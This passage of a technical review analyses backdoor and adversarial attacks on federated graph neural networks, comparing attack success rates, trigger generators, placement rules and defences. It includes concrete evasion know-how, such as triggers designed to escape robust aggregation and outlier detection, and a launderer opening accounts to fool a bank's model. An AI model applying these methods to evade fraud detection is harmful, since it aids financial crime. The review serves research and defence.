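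In *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues reran the comparison as a baseline for a defence. They used ten clients, two of them malicious, and the server picked five in each round. They inserted three-node triggers into half of the malicious clients' graphs. The model was GIN, which sums the states of each node's neighbours. Besides random triggers and Opt-GDBA, they tested an attack that uses motifs, small patterns that recur in graphs. The table gives the mean attack success rates over five runs, in percent, under plain averaging.

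| Dataset | Random | Motif | Opt-GDBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 29 | 55 | 87 |
| PROTEINS | 30 | 64 | 93 |
| DD | 30 | 41 | 79 |
| AIDS | 25 | 38 | 85 |

Opt-GDBA's lead over random triggers is 48 to 63 points, even larger than on BITCOIN and DD in the original experiments. These success rates count only misclassified graphs, so they exclude graphs that truly belong to the target class, but they still include the model's ordinary errors. On NCI1, an unattacked model was 80% accurate, so much of the 29% for random triggers could be mistakes the model would have made anyway. On AIDS, a set of molecules, the unattacked model was 99.7% accurate, so nearly all of the 25% must come from the attack.

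An attacker can improve on random triggers without a generator. The motif attack, which doesn't use one, beat random triggers by 10 to 34 points, and Opt-GDBA beat the motif attack by a further 29 to 46. If Opt-GDBA kept to the three-node limit, the arrangement of edges can't account for much of that second lead, because three nodes can form only two connected shapes, a path and a triangle. The lead would have to come largely from the trigger's features, its position or how it is matched to each graph.

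Learned triggers also reduced clean accuracy less than random ones did on three of the four datasets. On PROTEINS, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 66.5% with random triggers but only to 72.5% with Opt-GDBA. Random triggers probably do more damage because a random three-node pattern already occurs in many clean graphs. When a malicious client relabels graphs that contain it, the model is trained on the same pattern with conflicting labels, which is much like adding errors to the training data. A distinctive trigger lets the model distinguish backdoored graphs from clean ones.

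Another paper, *Hide and Find*, reports weaker results for Opt-GDBA. Yang and colleagues also tested their attack with fine-tuning and with non-identical client data, and designed a certified defence against it.

### Separating position from shape

Yang and colleagues tested which part of the generator matters by switching off one kind of learning at a time on BITCOIN. The last column of the table corrects for test graphs that already had the target label, half of the total. If all of these counted as successes, a reported rate of $r$ means a rate of $2r - 1$ on the remaining graphs. If some did not, the true rate on the remaining graphs is higher.

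| Position | Shape | Attack success rate (%) | Minimum rate on graphs with another label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 63 | 26 |
| Learned | Random | 72–77 | 44–54 |
| Random | Learned | about 81 | about 62 |
| Learned | Learned | 99 | 98 |

Learning the position of a random trigger adds 9 to 14 points to the reported rate, and learning its shape adds about 18. Each adds more when the other has already been learned. Position then adds 18 points, and shape adds 22 to 27. Shape adds more than position in both cases, though sometimes by only a few points.

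Random triggers fail on 37% of graphs. Learning only the shape cuts that roughly in half, and learning only the position cuts it by between a quarter and two fifths. If the two effects were independent, the complete attack would still fail on 12% to 14% of graphs, but it fails on only 1%. This is consistent with how the generator works, since it designs edges and features for the nodes it has selected. On arbitrary nodes, the same design component has to work with surroundings that may suit the attack badly.

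"Shape" in this comparison includes both features and edges, so the 18-point difference is not evidence that the trigger's edges matter. Zhu and colleagues used triggers with only three nodes, so the edges can hardly have mattered there. Testing a version of Opt-GDBA that learned only features, or only edges, would show which of the two matters.

BITCOIN's small graphs, which average about 15 nodes, should also make random placement relatively effective. Four nodes drawn at random from a 15-node graph include at least one of its four most important nodes 76% of the time. In a graph with 284 nodes, about the average for DD, the chance is below 6%. Learning the trigger's position could therefore add more on large graphs than the BITCOIN figures suggest, at least if a few nodes in those graphs are much better places for a trigger than the rest.

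### Whether important nodes are the best place

Experiments on non-federated training cast doubt on that last condition. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) ranked each graph's nodes with GNNExplainer, a tool that finds the parts of a graph that contribute most to a model's prediction. They compared triggers placed on the most important nodes, the least important nodes and random nodes, using a set of molecules and a set of Facebook activity graphs.

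Triggers on the least important nodes worked about as well as triggers on random nodes, and both worked better than triggers on the most important nodes. The only exception was GraphSAGE on the Facebook data. With GIN the choice made little practical difference, because all three placements succeeded more than 93% of the time. Xu, Xue and Picek suggest that a trigger on the most important nodes destroys the structure that distinguishes the classes, so the model has to use more of its capacity to tell the classes apart and has less left for the trigger. They recommend the least important nodes, arguing that changes there are harder to detect.

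*Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) later compared trigger positions among a node's features rather than among nodes. It used Cora and CiteSeer, citation networks in which each node is a publication and each feature records whether a certain word appears in it. The trigger changed 5% of a node's features, or about 72 words on Cora. Triggers on the least important features generally did better than triggers on the most important ones, sometimes by a wide margin.

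To explain the difference, they ran GNNExplainer again on the backdoored model and checked whether the trigger's features were now among the most important. For successful attacks they generally were. In one case the attack failed even though the model relied on the trigger's features. That model was trained with triggers on the most important features, where it had also learned to recognise the original pattern, so the two patterns interfered with each other.

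Opt-GDBA puts the trigger on the nodes with the highest scores, which is the opposite of the placement these experiments support. However, GNNExplainer measures how much a node contributes to a clean model's prediction of the true label, while Opt-GDBA's scores are part of a generator designed to produce the target label. A high Opt-GDBA score may therefore mark a node where a trigger works well. Comparing the two rankings on the same graphs would show whether they agree.

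The conditions in the earlier work also favoured random placement. On the molecules, Xu, Xue and Picek used triggers of about six nodes in graphs of 30, with no honest clients to dilute the result. They poisoned only 5% of the training graphs. In their federated experiments, Yang and colleagues poisoned half the graphs of a fifth of the clients, or about 10% of the total if clients hold equal amounts, yet random four-node triggers reached only 40% to 63%. Good placement may matter mainly when the trigger is small and has little influence on the model, since almost any position seems to be enough when the trigger is large and the attacker trains the whole model.

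Some other ways to choose a position take less computation than training a generator. *Bkd-FedGNN* (2023), a benchmark for backdoors in federated graph models, includes placement by degree (the number of neighbours a node has) and by clustering, alongside random placement. The ablation on BITCOIN compares learned positions with random ones. A simple rule such as "use the nodes with the most neighbours" would be a harder baseline to beat, and an attacker could apply it without running any model.

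### A trigger fitted to each node

Opt-GDBA attacks models that classify whole graphs. In *FGLBA*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar attack on models that classify single nodes. They argue that earlier attacks on federated graph learning mostly borrowed their methods from ordinary graph models or federated image models, and so neglected both the quality of the trigger and how conspicuous the malicious models were.

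The generator takes a target node's features and information about its neighbourhood, and produces a trigger for that node alone. This removes much of the placement problem, because the attacker already knows which node's label should change, and the trigger has to be near that node. The remaining task is to find a pattern that makes the model assign that node to the target class. An account with many small payments might need a different pattern from one with a few large ones.

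Lu and colleagues train the generator and the malicious clients' models by bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In its general form,

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(w^*(\phi), \phi\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{w}\, L_{\text{train}}(w, \phi)$$

The inner problem is to train the best malicious model $w^*$ for a given generator $\phi$. The outer problem is to find the generator whose resulting model gives the strongest attack. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every small change to the generator, so FGLBA improves the model and generator iteratively, much as Opt-GDBA does.

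The larger difference from Opt-GDBA is that the malicious clients in FGLBA optimise their models jointly to try to get past defences on the server. A client working alone has to put the whole backdoor into its own update, which can make that update an outlier that robust aggregation discounts. Clients that coordinate could spread the change across their updates so that none looks extreme, or keep the updates from resembling one another too closely. Coordination requires communication outside the federated protocol, which is easy if one attacker has compromised several clients and harder if the clients are separate institutions.

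On four real-world datasets, FGLBA outperformed every attack that Lu and colleagues compared it with and bypassed all six defences they tried. Those defences were designed for federated learning in general, not specifically for graphs.

### Backdoor or adversarial example?

Both attacks optimise the trigger against a trained model, which makes their success rates harder to interpret. An adversarial example, which is an input with small changes chosen to alter the prediction, can fool even a neural network that nobody has poisoned. A generator that sees the graph and has trained against the global model can exploit the same weaknesses, so some of its triggers might work even if every client had been honest.

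Random triggers have less of this problem because they do not depend on the model. If a random pattern changes the prediction far more often in the poisoned model than in a clean one, the poisoned training must be responsible. The equivalent check for a learned trigger is to train a generator against a global model built without malicious clients and measure how often its triggers succeed. Subtracting that rate from the full attack's success rate would give the backdoor's contribution.

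The check matters most for the attack with one malicious client. If most of its 67% to 78% success rate came from adversarial changes, a defence that removed every poisoned update would hardly reduce that rate. In that case, a participant could also behave honestly throughout training, keep a copy of the final model and attack it afterwards.

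## Can the attack work without relabelling training graphs?

The attack can work without relabelling training graphs, at least in experiments. *NI-GDBA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposed an attack that leaves all training data clean and searches for harmful changes to test graphs once the global model is finished. In an independent test, it succeeded 85% to 88% of the time. A later attack, FedShift, alters some training graphs but keeps their labels. It lost almost none of its success when the malicious share fell from 20% to 5%. However, it is doubtful whether either attack plants a backdoor.

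### Why relabelling weakens an attack and exposes it

A model that already classifies a graph correctly learns little more from it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that raises the score of a graph's labelled class is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that label. If there are two classes and the model is 95% sure of a graph's true label, a clean copy of the graph produces a gradient of 0.05. If a malicious client adds a trigger that the model doesn't yet recognise and switches the label, the gradient is 0.95, or 19 times as large. When a client relabels a tenth of such graphs, they contribute about two thirds of its total gradient magnitude, and its update may differ visibly from those of honest clients.

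Honest clients don't train on graphs that contain the trigger, so averaging their updates with the malicious client's weakens the backdoor. The malicious client can compensate by poisoning more graphs or enlarging its update, but either makes the attack easier to detect. *Hide and Find* presents this dilemma as the main weakness of earlier attacks.

Relabelled graphs are also easy to spot for anyone who can inspect them. Xia, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* that the changed labels are often blatantly wrong and that simple filtering can catch them. The server in a federated system can't see the graphs, and a dishonest bank would not report itself. But the attacker could also be a launderer who is a customer of an honest bank, and who can create transactions but not label them, because the bank's investigators do that.

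### Poisoning only graphs of the target class

An attacker who cannot change labels can insert the trigger only into training graphs that already belong to the target class. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes this as the standard clean-label approach. But the model can classify these graphs without the trigger. According to *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), existing graph backdoors generally fail in this setting because the model treats the trigger as unimportant.

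*Boosting clean label backdoor attacks on graph classification* describes the problem as a competition between ordinary features and the trigger. It proposes poisoning graphs that the model classifies with low confidence or repeatedly forgets during training. In the example above, a graph whose label has a predicted probability of 55% exerts a force of 0.45, nine times that of a graph at 95%, so the trigger is more likely to be useful.

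An unusual trigger can still be detected when the poisoned graphs keep their true labels. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) reports that outlier detectors easily find triggers made of rare subgraphs. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack* avoids this by using nodes that occur naturally in the training graphs as the trigger. These attacks address ordinary training on one dataset, where no honest clients dilute the effect of the poisoned graphs.

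### Searching for a weakness in the finished model

NI-GDBA uses no poisoning. According to *Hide and Find*, the malicious clients wait until training is complete, then use their own clean graphs to train a generator against the final global model. The generator learns perturbations that change the model's prediction to the target label. This resembles Opt-GDBA's generator training without the step that trains a poisoned model, so the server receives no malicious update that it could average away or detect.

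Zhu and colleagues tested NI-GDBA alongside Opt-GDBA. Under plain averaging, NI-GDBA's success rate was 87% on NCI1, 88% on PROTEINS, 85% on DD and 87% on AIDS. Opt-GDBA did better on PROTEINS, slightly worse on AIDS, clearly worse on DD and about the same on NCI1. With NI-GDBA, clean accuracy matched the unattacked model's to two decimal places on all four datasets, as expected if the attack did not alter training.

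These results are close to the control experiment that is missing for learned triggers, in which a generator is trained against an unpoisoned model. An attacker can reach success rates of 85% or more without a backdoor, so Opt-GDBA's high success rates alone are not evidence that its poisoning works. The results don't rule out that the poisoning helps, because the two attacks use different generators and may alter graphs by different amounts.

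The search can be unreliable. In one set of tests in *Hide and Find*, NI-GDBA succeeded on every triggered graph in three datasets but on only 12% of those in Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules. Changing a graph can abruptly alter the prediction, and a search that starts from nothing may converge slowly or get stuck.

### FedShift's first stage

Liu, Li and colleagues designed FedShift, the attack in *Hide and Find*, to give this search a better starting point. Before federated training begins, each malicious client trains a model on its own data, then trains a generator that produces a "shifter". The shifter is a set of changes to the features of selected nodes, and it does not change the edges. In the low-budget tests, it altered a tenth of the features on a tenth of the nodes in a tenth of the client's training graphs. For an average molecule in NCI109, that is about four features on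 each of three nodes.

FedShift selects the nodes with the highest clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. For a node with $d$ neighbours and $T$ triangles passing through it, the coefficient is

$$c = \frac{2T}{d(d-1)}$$

This rule can't matter much on at least one dataset. Gossipcop graphs, which record how news stories spread on Twitter, average 57.5 nodes and 56.5 edges. If they are all connected, they must all be trees, which contain no triangles, so every node has a coefficient of zero. FedShift still succeeded on at least 99% of Gossipcop graphs in the dilution test below.

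The generator learns the feature changes by minimising the sum of three losses $L_i$, each multiplied by its own weight $\lambda_i$:

$$L = \sum_{i} \lambda_i L_i, \qquad i \in \{\text{dist},\, \text{homo},\, \text{ce}\}$$

The distance loss $L_{\text{dist}}$ pulls the altered graph towards the target class. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that the client's model computes for each graph just before classifying it. The client sorts the embeddings of its target-class graphs into three clusters and finds the cluster centre $c_{\text{near}}$ closest to the altered graph's embedding $v_p$. The loss is then

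$$L_{\text{dist}} = 1 - \cos(v_p, c_{\text{near}})$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. Using several clusters helps if the target class contains distinct types. For example, if some launderers send money in circles and others fan it out, the average of all launderers may resemble neither type.

The homogeneity loss $L_{\text{homo}}$ keeps the altered nodes from standing out among their neighbours. For every edge it compares the features of the two nodes, and it adds a penalty if their similarity falls below a threshold $\tau$:

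$$L_{\text{homo}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E} \max\big(0,\; \tau - \text{sim}(x_u, x_v)\big)$$

The cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{ce}}$ opposes the distance loss. It rises as the client's model gives the graph's original label a lower probability, which discourages the generator from moving the graph across the decision boundary into the target class. With two classes, the loss is 0.05 when the original label has a probability of 95%, 0.51 at 60% and 0.92 at 40%. Because the loss rises smoothly through the boundary at 50%, a graph can still cross if the distance loss has a large enough weight. This is the boundary of the client's model, and the global model's boundary may be different.

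The client selects graphs that its model classifies correctly, preferring those farthest from the target class. It applies the shifter to them and trains on the results with their original labels. If the shifter lowers the model's confidence in the original label from 95% to 60%, the graph's force in training is 0.40, compared with 0.95 for the relabelled graph in the earlier example. The client's update should therefore look more like an honest one. The client can also adjust its generator to each new global model.

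A feature-only attack could be easier to carry out. A launderer can't delete past payments to create a trigger, but may be able to change the amount or timing of new ones. In a molecule, by contrast, a numerical change to a node's features might not correspond to any real atom.

### The second stage

When training ends, each malicious client freezes the global model and continues training its generator. The goal is now to make the model output the target label, so the loss that protected the original label disappears:

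$$L_{\text{stage 2}} = \ell\big(f_{w^*}(G_p),\, y_t\big) + \lambda_{\text{homo}} L_{\text{homo}}$$

Here $w^*$ denotes the parameters of the final global model and $G_p$ is the altered graph. The attack keeps the homogeneity loss so that the changes are hard to notice.

To attack a test graph, the malicious clients combine their perturbations. They all rank nodes by the same rule, so their changes should fall largely on the same nodes, whereas random local triggers land in different places. The clients must cooperate after training, and someone must be able to alter the chosen nodes.

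### Fewer malicious clients

Liu and colleagues tested dilution by keeping four malicious clients and adding honest ones, which cut the malicious share from 20% to 10% and then 5%. They used two malicious clients for DD, which has fewer graphs. The other datasets were three sets of molecules, Gossipcop and a set of Ethereum transaction graphs. The competing attacks included GTA, which comes from non-federated graph learning and fits a trigger to each graph. The table gives the mean attack success rate (%) over the six datasets, calculated from the results for each dataset.

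| Attack | 20% malicious | 10% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random triggers | 34 | 12 | 10 |
| GTA | 84 | 61 | 41 |
| Opt-GDBA | 56 | 27 | 19 |
| NI-GDBA | 73 | 76 | 88 |
| FedShift | 97 | 96 | 96 |

*Hide and Find* reports that traditional methods lost an average of 25.6% to 53.3% of their success between the first column and the last, while FedShift lost less than 5%. The 25.6% is Opt-GDBA's average percentage loss across the six datasets. It understates the attack's typical loss because its success rate on DD rose from 3% to 9%, which counts as a 200% gain. On the other five datasets, Opt-GDBA lost an average of 71% of its success.

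The range covers only the three attacks that relabel training graphs. NI-GDBA did not become weaker. Its apparent improvement comes mostly from Mutagenicity, where its success rate rose from 12% to 95%. The 95% result may be a copying error, because it matches FedShift's in success rate, clean accuracy and a score that combines the two. Without Mutagenicity, NI-GDBA's success rate went from 85% to 87%. So FedShift is not the only attack that resists dilution, though it was more successful overall.

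Adding clients to the test reduced the weight of the malicious ones, but it also left each client with fewer training graphs. If the NCI109 training graphs were spread evenly, each client had about 165 of them with 20 clients and 41 with 80. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a malicious client would have had about 16 poisoned graphs in the first case and four in the second. Having so few poisoned graphs may have weakened the poisoning attacks, in addition to dilution.

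### How much each stage contributes

FedShift's adjustments during federated training shortened its final search. With four malicious clients among 40 (two among 20 for DD), it reached the same success rate as NI-GDBA in 98.3% fewer training epochs, or passes over the data. Without the adjustments, the reduction was 90.3%. If NI-GDBA needed 1,000 epochs, FedShift would need about 17 with the adjustments and 97 without them.

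These figures cover only the search after training, not the work of training the generator beforehand and adjusting it over 40 rounds. An attacker with a copy of the finished model is unlikely to be in a hurry, so a search that converges more reliably would probably be more useful than a faster one.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to measure their effects. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Tuning" means adjusting the generator during federated training.

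| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 1 and tuning | Stages 1 and 2 | Stages 1 and 2 and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 41 | 48 | 73 | 76 |
| NCI109 | 42 | 51 | 77 | 69 |
| Mutagenicity | 63 | 64 | 69 | 67 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 51 | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 72 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Gossipcop | 98 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mean | 61 | 75 | 86 | 85 |

Adding the second stage raises the mean success rate from 61% to 86%. Tuning then speeds up the search but doesn't raise the success rate further. Liu and colleagues did not run the second stage alone, so it is less clear how much the first stage contributes. Some of the 61% must also be errors the models would have made without the attack, because they classified only 56% to 66% of clean graphs correctly on the first four datasets.

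The ablation results are hard to reconcile with the dilution test. The complete attack reached 69% on NCI109 and 67% on Mutagenicity in the ablation, but at least 95% on both in the dilution test, whatever the malicious share, even though the proportions of altered graphs and features were the same. The global models in the ablation were also less accurate on clean graphs, so something else about the training must have differed. The comparison between stages may still hold, but the success rates seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

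### Planted or merely found?

Yang and colleagues' survey, *Graph Neural Backdoor*, defines a backdoor attack as one that inserts a trigger during training. NI-GDBA does not meet this definition. Li, Shi, Wei and Dong called it a backdoor attack in the title of their 2025 paper, but *Hide and Find*, which they wrote with Liu, classes it as an adversarial attack. Zhu and colleagues count it as a backdoor with "natural" triggers that exploit patterns already in the graphs. For a bank relying on the model, the effect is much the same as that of a backdoor, since the model works normally until someone presents a graph with the right changes. But an honest client could run the same search on its own copy of the model.

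FedShift is a harder case because its malicious clients do tamper with training data. According to *Hide and Find*, the global model already contains a backdoor when the second stage begins. The first-stage shifters support this, since they often worked before being tuned against the global model, even though the generator had learned to keep graphs on their original side of the boundary. But they could have worked for other reasons. Several clients' shifters together may push a graph across a boundary that one shifter alone would not, and adversarial changes designed for one model often fool another trained on similar data.

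The labels are a stronger reason for doubt. A clean-label backdoor pairs its trigger with the target label, so the model can learn to associate the two. FedShift instead pairs its shifter with the original label, which should teach the model to ignore the shift. Adversarial training, a standard defence, similarly trains a model on altered inputs with their correct labels.

Other results also suggest that the attack depends little on poisoning. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of poisoned graphs from 10% to 30%, the success rate stayed high but did not clearly increase, whereas it rose steadily when they let the shifter alter more features. The first result is weak evidence, since an attack that already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve. FedShift also resists dilution, as one would expect if there were no backdoor to dilute.

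FedShift's head start may come from the generator rather than the global model. By the end of training, the generator has learned from the client's data and, with tuning, from a series of earlier global models. That would explain the shorter search even if the shifted training graphs had no effect. Researchers could test this by training a second global model without those graphs and running the second stage against it from the same generator. If the search were just as fast and successful, the poisoning would be unnecessary.

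The answer matters for defence, because blocking malicious updates can't remove a weakness that honest training produces. FedShift did at least as well as its rivals against three server defences, but that could be because its updates escaped detection or because they were never needed. Zhu and colleagues reduced NI-GDBA's success rate to 8–10% with GBHinder, a defence in which honest clients constrain their own training. With no planted backdoor to remove, GBHinder must have made the model less sensitive to the perturbations. Its penalty on differences between the internal states of neighbouring nodes may have done this by limiting how far a few altered nodes can move the prediction.

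## What changes when each client holds part of one large network?

When each client holds part of one large network, the attacker targets single nodes instead of whole graphs, and small triggers usually work better. On malicious clients in *Bkd-FedGNN*, a benchmark of more than 8,000 training runs, most attacks on nodes succeeded over 90% of the time, while the best attack on whole graphs reached 82%. For honest clients, where a money launderer would need the backdoor to work, the benchmark gives example success rates of 25% for nodes and 62% for whole graphs.

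### Cutting the network

Suppose each account in a payment network belongs to one of $K$ equally large banks, chosen at random. The two accounts in a payment are then at the same bank with probability about $1/K$. If each bank keeps only the payments between its own accounts, five banks together keep about a fifth of the edges, and 20 banks keep about a twentieth. Cora, a citation network, has 2,708 publications and 5,278 citations between them, so each publication has 3.9 neighbours on average. After a random division among five clients, each publication would have about 0.8 neighbours on average.

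Real divisions are less random, since customers of one bank often pay each other. Many experiments imitate this by using the Louvain algorithm to find communities (groups of nodes with many edges among themselves) and giving each client whole communities. This loses far fewer edges than a random division.

Splitting the network among clients also makes training harder when no one is attacking. *S2FGL* (2025) reports that the split disrupts the label signals nodes would otherwise receive through the network, and that clients' models tend to drift apart because their subgraphs have different structures.

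Some nodes may belong to several clients, such as a company that is a customer of two banks. *Bkd-FedGNN*, a 2023 preprint, varied the share of overlapping data from 10% to 50% and found that attacks became more successful as it rose. The suggested reason is that shared nodes and their edges help the backdoor reach honest clients. But the evidence is mixed across datasets. The success rate hardly changed on one co-author network and dipped at 20% overlap on a network of computer products. Clean accuracy also rose with overlap on most datasets, so the extra data may simply have helped the models learn everything better, including the trigger.

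### How far a trigger reaches

A model with two layers classifies a node using only information from within two steps of it. For example, suppose one bank holds accounts A, B and C, with payments between A and B and between B and C. Another bank holds accounts E and F, with a payment between them, and A has also paid E. The attacker opens three new accounts, T1, T2 and T3, makes payments between each pair, and sends one payment from T1 to A.

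Let each layer replace a node's state with the average of its own state and its neighbours' states. The three trigger accounts start at 1 and all others at 0, so the final state of an account measures how much of the trigger's signal has arrived. In the whole network, the first layer gives A a state of 1/4, because T1 is one of the four accounts in its average. T1 itself drops to 3/4, because its average includes A. The second layer then gives A

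$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} + 0 + 0\right) = 0.25$$

If the payment between the banks is missing, A has one honest neighbour fewer, and the same calculation gives 0.36.

| Account | Steps from T1 | Signal in the whole network | Signal without the edge A–E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| B | 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| E | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The trigger strongly affects only the account it touches, so an attacker needs roughly ten triggers to change the labels of ten accounts. Losing the edge between the banks protects E completely but makes the trigger stronger at A. This may be one reason why node attacks in both *Bkd-FedGNN* and the experiments of Wan and colleagues, described below, were more successful when the network was divided among clients at random than when it was divided by community.

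An attack like this is also easier to carry out than one that rewires a whole graph. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack by Yourself*, describe the usual aim as making a model misclassify a test node only when the attacker has attached a trigger to it. The attacker can do this by adding nodes and edges without deleting any, and a launderer can add them by opening accounts and making payments. But the accounts have to be at the right bank. If T1 were at a different bank from A, the payment connecting them would be among the lost edges, and A's bank would never see the rest of the trigger.

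### Putting a centralised attack inside one client

Most attacks on node classifiers come from centralised training, where the attacker can see the whole network. To use one in a federation, a malicious client treats its own part as the whole network. It attaches triggers to some of its nodes, relabels those nodes and otherwise follows the protocol. In *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*, Wan, Shi and colleagues (2025) put the triggers on previously unlabelled nodes, so the malicious client did not have to overwrite any true labels. A malicious bank could do the same by attaching triggers to accounts that nobody has investigated and labelling them legitimate.

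Four attacks recur in these experiments, and they differ in how they build the trigger. The subgraph-based attack (SBA) is the simplest and needs no knowledge of the model. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), the original version for whole graphs used random triggers in random positions, as Xu and colleagues later did in federated learning.

The Graph Trojan Attack (GTA) learns a trigger for each input from the node features and surrounding connections. According to *BadImplant* (2026), it then replaces a small part of the existing graph with that trigger.

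UGBA, the Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack, also generates its triggers, but it makes them closely resemble the nodes they attach to and works within a limited attack budget. The resemblance helps the triggers survive defences that delete edges between dissimilar nodes. However, a trigger that resembles its neighbour can still be unusual in the network as a whole, for example if the neighbour is unusual too. DPGBA, a distribution-preserving attack, therefore generates triggers that match the statistics of the original data.

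A malicious client can only match its trigger to the statistics of its own part of the network. If the client is a bank whose customers are mostly small shops, a trigger that looks ordinary there might stand out at a bank that serves large companies.

The table shows the success rates, in percent, that *FedLSG* reports for three of these attacks when the server used no defence. The researchers divided each network among 20 clients by community, and 60% of the clients were malicious in each of 200 rounds. Citeseer, Pubmed and the much larger Ogb-arxiv are citation networks, and Flickr is a network of images.

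| Dataset | Nodes | SBA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 47.8 | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 51.0 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Ogb-arxiv | 169,343 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 95.4 |

The generated triggers did far better than random ones on every network, but a malicious share of 60% is very high. At that level the attackers outweigh the honest clients in every average, so the table is weak evidence of what one or two dishonest banks could do.

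*FedLSG* attributes the zeros for SBA to size, arguing that message passing in a large network dilutes the influence of a few poisoned nodes. This seems inconsistent with the example above, where only the nodes within two steps of A matter, however many others there are. A small number of poisoned nodes could still have too little weight in training. But even a trigger with no effect should score above zero if the model sometimes assigns ordinary nodes to the target class by mistake. On Flickr, the model misclassified more than half of the clean nodes but never put a triggered node in the target class. It probably hardly ever predicted that class, and the rate might have been higher with another target label. If the model did hardly ever predict the target class, almost none of the generated triggers' successes can be ordinary errors, which makes their rates of 83% and 87% more impressive.

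Wan and colleagues found random triggers much more effective. They used four-node triggers, a two-layer GCN and a malicious share of 30%. With plain averaging and a random division of the nodes, the attack succeeded on 81% of triggered nodes on Cora, 96% on PubMed, 80% and 84% on two networks of co-authors, and 95% on Photo, a network of products that Amazon customers buy together. When they divided PubMed by community, the rate was still 94%. *FedLSG* reported 51% for a random trigger on the same network, with twice the malicious share. The two research teams may have poisoned different numbers of nodes or chosen different target labels, and either difference could matter more than the number of attackers.

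### How Bkd-FedGNN works

These results come from papers about defences, where finding out why an attack works was unnecessary. *Bkd-FedGNN*, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in 2025, systematically varies the attack for both nodes and whole graphs.

The benchmark separates every attack into two steps. Trigger generation is a function $\varphi$ that takes a graph's features $X$ and its connections $A$ and produces a trigger $g$. Trigger injection is a function $a$ that inserts the trigger into the graph:

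$$g = \varphi(X, A), \qquad A_{\text{poisoned}} = a(g, A)$$

This lets the attacker combine any trigger with any placement rule. The attacker generates "universal" triggers from a random graph model without looking at the data. Besides Erdős–Rényi graphs, the benchmark includes Watts–Strogatz graphs, in which a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other, and Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes have many of the edges. For graph classification, it also includes random regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. The "adaptive" triggers are GTA and, for node classification only, UGBA. The placement rules select nodes at random, nodes with many neighbours, or nodes with high clustering scores.

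The seven networks for node classification are Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, two co-author networks (CS and Physics), and two networks of products bought together on Amazon (Photo and Computers). The six datasets for graph classification are AIDS and NCI1, which contain molecules; PROTEINS-full, ENZYMES and DD, which contain proteins; and COLORS-3, which contains synthetic graphs in which the model has to count the green nodes. The researchers trained GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE on all of them, always with five clients that all took part in every round.

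The main experiments cover every combination of five trigger types, three trigger positions, three architectures and the datasets, which comes to 315 configurations for nodes and 270 for whole graphs. Another 1,140 configurations vary the other factors one at a time and keep the rest at their defaults of one malicious client, a random trigger in a random position, and a poisoning rate of 10%. So the benchmark shows how trigger type and position interact, but not, for example, whether a larger trigger can make up for a lower poisoning rate. The researchers ran every configuration five times.

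### What mattered most

In whole-graph classification, attack success depended heavily on the choice of trigger and its position. With GCN, Watts–Strogatz triggers on nodes with high clustering scores succeeded about 82% of the time, compared with about 14% for GTA triggers in random positions. Attacks on node classification had less room to improve, because a large majority already succeeded more than 90% of the time.

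The table below shows how each factor changed the success rate in the 2025 version. The default trigger for nodes had three nodes, and the default for whole graphs was a tenth of the average graph's size.

| Factor | Attacks on nodes | Attacks on whole graphs |
|---|---|---|
| More malicious clients (1 to 5 of the 5) | Higher for GCN and GAT, lower for GraphSAGE | Higher for GAT and GraphSAGE, lower for GCN |
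| Larger trigger (3 to 10 nodes, or 10% to 50% of an average graph) | Higher for GCN, lower for GAT and GraphSAGE | Higher for all three |
| Trigger type | Adaptive better on most models | Universal better |
| Trigger position | Many neighbours or high clustering much better than random | The same for GCN, but random better for GAT and GraphSAGE |
| Higher poisoning rate (10% to 50%) | Slightly lower | Higher |
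| Later start (up to halfway through training) | Lower for all three | Lower for all three |

The 2025 version also lists takeaways, according to which attacks grow stronger with more malicious clients, a higher poisoning rate, adaptive triggers and prominent positions. The table contains at least one exception to each. The preprint's summary across all the datasets differs from this list. In that summary, node attacks weaken as the number of malicious clients rises, and a higher poisoning rate helps attacks on nodes as well as on whole graphs.

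In the detailed results of both versions, larger triggers make attacks on whole graphs more effective, starting late weakens the attack, and adaptive triggers do better on nodes but worse on whole graphs. The effect of the number of attackers is much less certain, at least in a federation of five clients. In *FedLSG*, which used 50 clients, attack success without a defense generally rose as the number of attackers increased from 10 to 50.

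The results on position also bear on whether an attacker needs to learn where to put a trigger. On whole graphs, choosing the nodes with the most neighbours beat random placement against GCN but not against GAT or GraphSAGE. An attacker who knows the architecture could use this rule against GCN, but it can't replace a learned position in general.

### Why nodes and whole graphs differ

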